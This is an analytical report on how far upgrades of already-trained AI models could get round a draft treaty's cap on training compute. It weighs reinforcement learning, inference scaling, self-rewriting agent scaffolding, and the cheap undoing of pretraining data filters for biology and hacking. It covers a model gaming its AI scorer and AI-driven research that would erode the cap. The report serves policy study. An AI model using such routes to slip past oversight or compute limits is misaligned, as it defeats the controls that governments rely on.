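Developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning, so any comparison with the draft treaty's limit is rough. Ord estimates that pretraining OpenAI's o3 took about 1e25 FLOP. If reinforcement learning took a tenth as much, it used 1e24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, which would buy 5e26 FLOP at MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 1e24 FLOP. If xAI's chart is right, half of that computation went to reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek's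 models, the table uses the estimates given earlier.

Its last column uses Ord's cube-root rule to estimate, for each model, the increase in pretraining that would be worth as much as one more run of 1e23 FLOP.

| Model | Reinforcement learning or post-training so far (FLOP) | Multiple of the 1e23 limit | Value of another 1e23, as extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3e22 to 1.7e23 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 17% to 75% |
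| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 3e23 | More than 3 | Less than 10% |
| OpenAI o3 | About 1e24 | About 10 | 3% |
| Grok 4 | About 2.5e26 | About 2,500 | 0.01% |

The limit looks strict for a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning. Another 1e23 FLOP of the same training would make almost no difference to Grok 4, and the strongest models of late 2026 have probably had reinforcement learning budgets well above R1's. For a model with only 1e21 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the same run would be equivalent to 4.7 times more pretraining. On these figures, a lawful run would improve the best models least. Weaker open-weight models with little post-training could gain much more, but mostly by catching up with existing models.

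The rule applies to more of the same training, but a violator might want to train a model in a different subject. R1 had learned contest mathematics thoroughly but software repair hardly at all, and the second stage of DeepSeek's work brought large gains in software repair. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming. If it had divided 3e23 FLOP equally among them, each would have received 5e22, half of what the draft treaty allows in one run. A violator who needed only one specialist could use the whole allowance on a subject that the original developer had ignored or deliberately left out.

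Turning a base model into a specialist through reinforcement learning would still require thousands of tasks in the subject and a fast, reliable way to score each attempt. Guo and colleagues found that when a second AI model did the scoring, R1 learned to get higher scores from it while its programming got worse. They limited that kind of training to the last 400 steps. In a field where a computer can check the answers, 1e23 FLOP could be enough to turn a good base model into a strong specialist. Where the only real check is a week of laboratory work, the project would probably run out of scored attempts long before it reached the limit on computation.

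## How far inference compute and scaffolding can replace training

The owner of a retained model can also get better results without changing its weights, by spending more computation on each task or by giving the model better software to work with. Neither counts as training under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If these methods can match the results of a much larger training run, a cap on training leaves a large loophole, but their gains may soon level off, in which case the weights still limit what the model can do.

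### The 2023 estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the gains from upgrading existing models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They sorted the methods into five kinds: giving a model tools such as a web browser, prompting it better, building scaffolding around it, choosing among many candidate solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning.

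Researchers have compared enhancements to AI models by their compute-equivalent gain, an estimate of how much more training computation a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions picked the best. The pair beat a model with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. Fine-tuning the checker took only 0.05% of the original training computation, but each answer took 200 times as much computation to produce.

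Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some to increasing it more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives a range of 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the one-time cost of fine-tuning, not the extra inference. Several of the methods change the weights, so a training cap might restrict them.

Two methods that leave the weights unchanged show more clearly how much extra inference compute is needed. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as at least 9 times more training compute would have, and it took about 10 times the inference compute. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly 10 times as much compute to train. LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute.

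These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have favoured tests that made a new method look good. The measure also becomes unreliable when extra training hardly improves a score, because any improvement from another method then looks enormous. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they thought some figures in that set of calculations were implausibly high. The measure is meaningless for most agent work, because a model without tools can't attempt the task.

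Since 2023, developers have started training models to reason at length, so part of the gain from step-by-step prompting is already in the weights of any strong retained model. But AI models can now design and test scaffolding themselves, whereas people used to write it by hand.

### Why the trade-off has limits

On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give the same score form a curve shaped like an L. In the middle, the curve slopes because a developer can make up for less of one with more of the other. The curve becomes nearly vertical at one end and nearly horizontal at the other, where extra compute of one kind replaces little of the other.

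The upright part of the L represents models with too little training. They either never produce the right answer or can't distinguish it from the wrong ones, so more inference doesn't help. The flat part represents the least inference any model needs, since even a very well trained one has to read the question and write a reply.

Majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer, shows how the upright part arises. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes help. If the right answer's share falls to 20% and the wrong answer's stays at 30%, more votes make the model more likely to submit the wrong answer.

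Epoch AI finds that trading training compute for inference compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Its *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats a rule of thumb from the researchers Villalobos and Atkinson, who expect each technique to save around one order of magnitude of compute.

A given increase in inference compute can replace much more training when a computer can check the answers. Davidson and colleagues describe two versions of AlphaCode, a system for contest programming that discards programs that fail the example tests. The version with 300 million weights, writing a million programs for each problem, beat one with 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much computation to train. The smaller one wrote 1,000 times as many programs, but each took about a thirtieth as much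 computation, so its inference compute was only about 33 times higher.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its simplified setting, extra inference helps more than extra training when the method of scoring answers is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### A test against published scores

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines whether inference undermines limits like those in the draft treaty. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at MIRI, which drafted the treaty, with Barnett as his mentor.

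He combined test results from the firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The main comparisons use four tests: graduate-level science, contest mathematics, reasoning over long documents, and the very broad Humanity's Last Exam. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this for models with different amounts of training and for models from different half-years.

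Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period. Models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. So did newer models, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The rate of gain from extra tokens showed no consistent trend.

His main figure is that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 25 times as much. It comes from graduate-level science questions, where models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while the others needed 111,300. But that is only 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

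The correction makes inference a better substitute for training than the post suggests. At the post's figure of 1.4, a hundredfold increase in inference has about the same effect as 27 times more training, close to the 25 times given by Ord's rule of thumb. At the corrected figure of 1.16, it has about the same effect as 53 times more training.

Even the corrected ratio is imprecise. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the gap between a model in one group and a model in the other could be from 0.5 to 1.5 orders. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation. If developers had split each training budget between model size and data in the usual efficient way, the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about 3.2 times smaller, and each of their tokens would take less compute. They would have needed only four or five times as much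 inference compute.

The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks, because each line joins the scores of different models rather than following one model as it uses more tokens. Scores on some tests are also near 100%, so they have to level off. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data are sparse and favour science and tasks with checkable answers. The data also leave out the method that worked well for AlphaCode, making many separate attempts and filtering them.

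Plateaus depend on the technique as well as the model. Ord observed in 2025 that many methods stopped helping beyond some amount of inference, and that researchers needed substantial time to get past each plateau, though they were making rapid progress. A treaty that limited only training would not keep the plateaus where they are, but one that froze research into inference methods might.

A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times as much training as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every setting. It gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but gained less than the smaller model on tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers.

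Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model generally benefits more on harder tests. Each slope comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so 5.15 could easily be inaccurate. If the general pattern holds, extra inference compute widens the gap on hard problems between the strongest retained models and the weaker open-weight ones.

### Experiments that change only the software

Experiments on one fixed model avoid the problem of comparing different models. Some of the clearest use ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main theme of work in 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which software prompts a model for a solution, tests it on the examples, and returns the errors to the model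 with a prompt for a better one.

Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes software that keeps a population of small Python programs for each puzzle. The software picks a promising program, shows the model where that program's output was wrong, and asks for a variation. It stops after at most 16 rounds. A program's score depends mostly on how well it reproduces the puzzle's examples, and slightly on how simple it is and how well its rule seems to fit the new grid. Imbue used the same software with three models. ARC Prize (2025) verified a similar system from the company Poetiq.

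| Model | Score alone | Score with refinement | Cost per puzzle with refinement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | Imbue |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | Imbue |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | Imbue |

Imbue used the public puzzles, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the first row. In its results, refinement raised Kimi K2.5's score to exactly that of an unaided Gemini 3 Flash, so it helped about as much as moving up one model. But Gemini 3 Flash with refinement still scored far below an unaided Gemini 3.1 Pro, so switching to the better model helped more than refinement did.

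Refinement can also be expensive. Gemini 3 Pro alone cost $0.81 per puzzle, and Poetiq's system cost 38 times as much to score 23 points higher. Refinement also needs a way to check each attempt, which the example grids provide in these puzzles. ARC Prize adds that the model must already know enough about the subject.

Other improvements make the model cheaper to run. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two kinds of software for running the model on these games. The standard kind carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the standard software to the other raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost of the whole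 test from $26,098 to $17,332.

A gain like this probably comes from removing an obstacle. The standard software made the model discard its own reasoning, and the same weights could do far more when that reasoning was kept. An inspector who tested GPT-6 Astra only with the standard software would have badly underestimated it.

Simple software can have a large effect. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents about 30 lines of instructions and a log of every move and its result, which they could search by writing code. This raised three leading models' scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outside developers who had scored 99% to 100% on the same games by July 2026, at a total cost of $400 to $2,986, but those developers could study the games in advance.

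Evidence on teams of agents is thinner. Fox and colleagues compared their single agent with a system in which a coordinator directs four specialists (an explorer, a theorist, a tester and a solver). Both used Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent scored 42.4% and the team 39.0%. Because the gap is small and the team's developers had published only one run per game, the result shows at most that a team isn't automatically better. It is weak evidence about how hundreds of agents would perform on a large project. They might finish sooner if the work divides into independent parts, but if a fifth of it has to be done in sequence, they can't finish more than five times as fast as a single agent.

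### Agents that rewrite their own software

A coding agent can improve its own scaffolding, because the scaffolding is a program. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that one such agent raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of real software repairs. The paper also acknowledges that five-minute time limits may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. Part of the gain may therefore have come from finishing more work within the experiment's time limit.

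*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for improving a stronger agent while keeping its language model fixed. It tested them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair. Two of the methods, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, generate many variants of the agent, run them on test tasks and build on those that do well. These two methods raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 86.7% and 88.3%.

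In each generation of their own method, the agent reads its own code, proposes several improvements, and builds each one separately from the same starting point. It then compares the resulting programs, discards changes that duplicate or conflict with each other, and writes a new version that combines the rest. Automatic checks confirm only that the new version works as a program, and the method never runs the variants on test tasks. This agent reached 85.6%.

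With only 60 tasks, the differences among the three final scores could be chance. An agent that selects its changes by their test scores may simply adapt to that test, but the third method gained nearly as much with no test scores to guide it. This suggests that the gains were not just adaptation to the test.

The cost is low compared with AI training. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) estimates that one run of its method costs about $22,000, less than a quarter of the roughly $100,000 cost of the largest permitted post-training run. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reduces the cost by having a language model compare proposed changes in pairs instead of testing each one.

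Scaffolding improved for one model can also help another, though perhaps by less. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a system that revises scaffolding based on records of an agent's failures. The revised scaffolding raised scores by roughly 8 to 10 points on three tests of AI agents, and by 5.6 points when used with a different model. If someone published such software during a cap, it could improve many retained models at once.

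The quality of the scaffolding depends partly on the model that designs it. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) tried to make small models do the work of large ones at a tenth of the cost ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). Using a cheaper model to diagnose failures and propose changes made more rounds affordable but produced worse software. A strong retained model would therefore be useful to a violator even if a weaker one did the final work, which is another argument for destroying the strongest weights.

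### More reliable or more capable

Scaffolding, like reinforcement learning, may add new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested which it does by giving models up to 128 attempts at each task and counting the tasks they solved at least once. The paper compared models that had improved scaffolding with stronger rivals that had ordinary scaffolding. The rivals were either larger models or the same model with more reasoning.

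On LawBench, where the task is to predict the criminal charges in a case, gpt-oss-20b with improved scaffolding beat the larger gpt-oss-120b by 16 percentage points on a single attempt. The larger model was ahead from 11 attempts onward, and after 64 attempts it had solved 60% of the tasks, compared with 56% for the smaller model.

The small model improved mostly in reliability. With its original scaffolding, it solved 53 of 100 tasks within 64 attempts. With the new scaffolding, it solved 49 of those tasks and 7 others.

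Scaffolding made more tasks possible when it helped the model gather information. On a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffolding repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved version searched for a name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. This extended what the system could do, although the model could presumably have understood the page all along.

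On the hardest tasks, none of the selected scaffolds raised a model above the stronger model it was compared with, at any number of attempts. On hard questions that required searching several documents, the 8-billion-weight model solved 71% to 73% within 128 attempts with improved scaffolding, compared with 71% with its original scaffolding. A model four times larger solved 78%. On hard tasks involving simulated phone and computer apps, improved scaffolding at best matched extra reasoning.

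These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the pattern may differ for the strongest ones. But it agrees with the comparison of the two gpt-oss models, where the one with more training generally gained more on the harder tests. Both results suggest that software and inference replace training best on problems a model can nearly solve, and worst on those far beyond it.

### Whether the gains add up

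A violator would combine every available method, so the total gain matters more than any single one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that step-by-step prompting is equivalent to at least 9 times more training compute, a trained checker to at least 26 times more, and an agent scaffold to at least 10 times more. If these gains multiplied, the three methods together would be equivalent to at least 2,340 times more training compute.

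Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains multiply like this, though they had too little data to test it. In one of their examples, AlphaCode's developers added six improvements in turn to a model that solved 6.7% of problems, raising its score to 12.2%. Two of the six accounted for nearly all of the gain, and three slightly lowered the score.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the gains from inference compute and scaffolding also overlap. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning raised the score from 35.2% to 62.7% with the standard software, but only from 96.7% to 98.6% with the better software. The second gain was small partly because the score was already close to 100%, but the model also had less need to reason at length on each move once it could keep its earlier work. Similarly, Fox and colleagues found that extra note-taking tools added little once an agent had the full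 log.

Methods should combine better when they address different weaknesses, as when a search tool supplies missing facts and a checker catches errors. When several methods all make a model check its reasoning, the largest single gain is probably a better estimate of their combined gain than the product of the individual gains.

### Turning inference into better weights

The limits of inference would matter less if the model could be trained on the results. Ord describes a loop that aims to do this, called iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly trains a model on answers it produced with extra inference. The model stays the same size but starts each round more capable.

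AlphaGo Zero shows how much a model can improve by training on the results of its own search. Its network suggested moves in the board game Go, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search selected. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

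The loop stopped improving after 40 days, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's results. By then the full system was rated 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone was rated only 3,055, so it had learned enough to play like a professional, but most of the system's superhuman strength still came from inference.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of the same process with language models. In a 2022 experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the researchers trained the models on the correct ones. This extra training used about 0.04% as much computation as the original training. Afterward, the smallest model outperformed one that had taken 22 times as much computation to train. But the comparison was with models that had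 no special training in programming, which made a large gain easier.

Training on checked answers worked much better than training on unchecked ones. In a related test, a larger model's unchecked solutions raised a score from 7.5% to 21.5%, and checked ones raised it to 38.2%.

More recent systems combine the loop with scaffolding. ARC Prize reports that SOAR, which trains open models on records of their own searches, solved up to 52% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that searches for better scaffolding, trains the model on records of that search, and searches again with the updated model.

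This evidence supports one or a few rounds of improvement in subjects where a computer can check the answers. It doesn't show that a general language model could keep improving for dozens of rounds, as AlphaGo Zero did. Ord notes that the gains might soon level off, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent can learn to satisfy a particular test or checker. It recommends training discoveries into the model only if they also work elsewhere.

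Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether companies already run the full loop, but he finds that the conditions for it are in place. His median estimate is that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls 73-fold a year, though his other estimates range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Developers also increasingly train smaller models on more text, which makes them cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that this is the right choice for anyone who plans to have a model attempt each problem many times. Many retained models would therefore already suit the loop.

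Unlike scaffolding, the loop changes the weights, so the draft treaty's limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training would apply. Whether the limit would stop anyone depends on which computation inspectors count. Suppose a model uses 37 billion weights for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and each round of training needs 4.3 billion tokens of good examples, about as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune its smaller models. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. In the table, the limit covers all rounds together.

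| Attempts per usable example | FLOP to generate the attempts | FLOP to train on the good ones | Rounds allowed if only training counts | Rounds allowed if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2e21 | 9.5e20 | 105 | 24 |
| 100 | 3.2e22 | 9.5e20 | 105 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2e23 | 9.5e20 | 105 | None |

The limit hardly restricts the loop if inspectors count only the compute used for training, but it becomes tight if they also count the attempts and the problems are so hard that most attempts fail. A model near the frontier has the most to learn from such problems. For a model that uses ten times as many weights per token, even one round at 100 attempts per example would take about 3.3e23 FLOP, more than three times the limit.

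## Whether the gains reach dangerous capabilities

People want a training cap because they fear particular abilities, above all help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that leads to stronger models. Higher scores in mathematics or programming don't show that an upgraded model could cause a disaster. In biology, one company tried to make its own model as dangerous as possible. In cybersecurity, testers have measured how much models gain from larger budgets. For AI research, most of the evidence is estimates by AI companies and forecasters.

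### Training a model for the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on chips. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. A small violator with a retained model would be in the same position. At MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 1e24 FLOP, the attacker could afford at least ten times as much further training as the draft treaty allows in one run.

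The researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They trained one version of gpt-oss on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity exercises. They also made sure refusals would not hide what either version could do.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It did well on written questions that require expert knowledge, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and scored below it on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. OpenAI classed o3 below "High", its label for a model that could give novices meaningful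 help in creating known biological threats.

The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues traced most of its failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of the software, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

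According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training could not bring the model to "High" in either field.

This is good evidence that someone with a model like gpt-oss could not have made it much more dangerous in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the models a cap would retain now. A model just below a dangerous level needs only a small gain to reach it, and gpt-oss started further below that level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they used simple scaffolding, and that more pretraining on the biology texts OpenAI had left out might have helped. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level in that area for this kind of training to matter.

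### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

If post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a developer might make the model safer by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction made no substantial difference.

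More thorough filtering works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes language models pretrained without text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The models did badly on questions related to biological threats but lost no general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining often fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

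But fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes very little compute compared with a training cap. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the size of the one in the study, it takes about 1.3e19 FLOP. The draft treaty would require approval only at 1e22 FLOP, nearly 800 times as much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

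Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, for example. The researchers pretrained models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million weights to 3 billion, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

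Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability for less than $80 at every model size. For the largest model, this took between 1.4e19 and 2.4e19 FLOP, less than 0.5% of its pretraining computation. Larger models needed more computation. If that amount kept rising in proportion to size, only a model with more than a trillion weights would need 1e22 FLOP, though nobody has tested whether results from small protein models extend that far.

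A different approach makes the missing knowledge harder to relearn. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. Retraining a model of 1 billion weights to match an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. But if the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, undoing the safeguard would still take only about 2.5e20 FLOP, a fortieth of the amount that requires approval.

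None of these barriers would show up in a count of training compute, so a cap could not protect them. Governments might protect them by keeping the most dangerous data out of circulation, so that a violator with plenty of chips would still lack what it needed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed sequences from the missing viral families and could not infer them from other proteins. But most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

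Filtering also has to happen before or during pretraining, so it comes too late for retained models. A cap would preserve what those models have already learned, and models have become much better at biology since gpt-oss. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites research showing that models available in 2026 can design working viral genomes. It adds that they do significantly better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work. A year earlier, gpt-oss fell short of experts on a comparable task even after fine-tuning. The tests are different, so the two results don't measure the size of the change, but moving to newer models seems to have improved performance more than fine-tuning did.

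Answering questions about an experiment is also easier than performing one. These studies all measure knowledge or prediction, not whether a person could make and release a pathogen with the model's help. A violator would still need laboratory skill, materials and time, which training the model further does not provide.

### Hacking with a larger budget

Extra inference did little for gpt-oss, but newer models benefit much more from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

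The success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings of the budget, each adding about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would reach 55% with 1.25 billion tokens. An attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so an attempt at 1.25 billion would cost around $250, which a government could easily afford.

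Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a chain of steps. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes 7. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute and showed no plateau.

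Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the company range, called The Last Ones. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer checkpoint, or saved state, of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. AISI also reports that the newer checkpoint completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This may be a direct example of further training making a model better at hacking, but with so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes on the company range could easily be luck.

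### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find its own way into a company network whose designers had considered likely threats and had their security design reviewed. Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy has no weakness deliberately built in for the model to discover.

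AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

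Some of the conditions helped the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They are a better guide to what a state could do with weights it controls, because the state could also run the model without safeguards.

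In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports a similar jump on its own tests. The FrontierCyber tasks in the table use real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | No run | Every completed run | AISI |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | Irregular |
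| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None | None | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | Irregular |

This jump doesn't measure what someone could achieve by upgrading GPT-5.6 Sol, because AISI and Irregular compared finished models, and their results don't separate the effect of a new base from the effect of later training. The two Astra models may have different bases despite their shared name. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that the company's base models had begun to improve again by 2026. Some of the gain may therefore have come from pretraining, which a cap would have prevented.

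The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on an earlier round of tests, describes AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. This fits the experience with gpt-oss, where training on hacking puzzles did not fix the model's poor time management. An owner who wanted a retained model to be better at hacking might do best to train it on long software projects, which would look innocent to an inspector.

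It also suggests that removing cyberattack material from a model's training has limited effect. The Chinese company Moonshot has tried this with a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), from the news site The Next Web, reports that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The removal therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with the right data can try to restore the lost skills.

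### Retained models as AI researchers

A model that couldn't hack a network or help make a virus might still undermine a cap by finding better ways to train AI. A laboratory could have a retained model read earlier research, propose a change to a training algorithm, write the code, run a small experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Everything except the experiment is inference, which the draft treaty doesn't limit. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research "could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone".

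The cap would then become weaker without anyone exceeding it. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a lawful run of 1e24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 9e24 FLOP does today, and 9e24 FLOP is nearly twice what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. If post-training methods improved as quickly, the 1e23 FLOP allowed for upgrading a retained model would achieve as much as 9e23 FLOP does today.

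The draft treaty forbids this kind of research, but it would enforce the ban largely by tracking the people who can do it. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. Inspectors could not track copies of a model through employment history, as they could with people.

Existing models already do a good deal of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

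IFP describes two more direct comparisons with people. Anthropic's models significantly outperformed humans given the same amount of time on a task to speed up the training of an AI model. On an open problem in AI safety, the models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar time. Both results come from Anthropic and are on tasks with a measurable outcome. IFP finds the evidence less clear on whether models can choose worthwhile problems, which is a large part of research.

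Forecasters differ on how soon AI could take over the whole process. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI systems do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The AI Futures Project's November update expects much faster progress. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They rely mainly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, which implies that AI alone makes the company's research about 1.8 times as fast.

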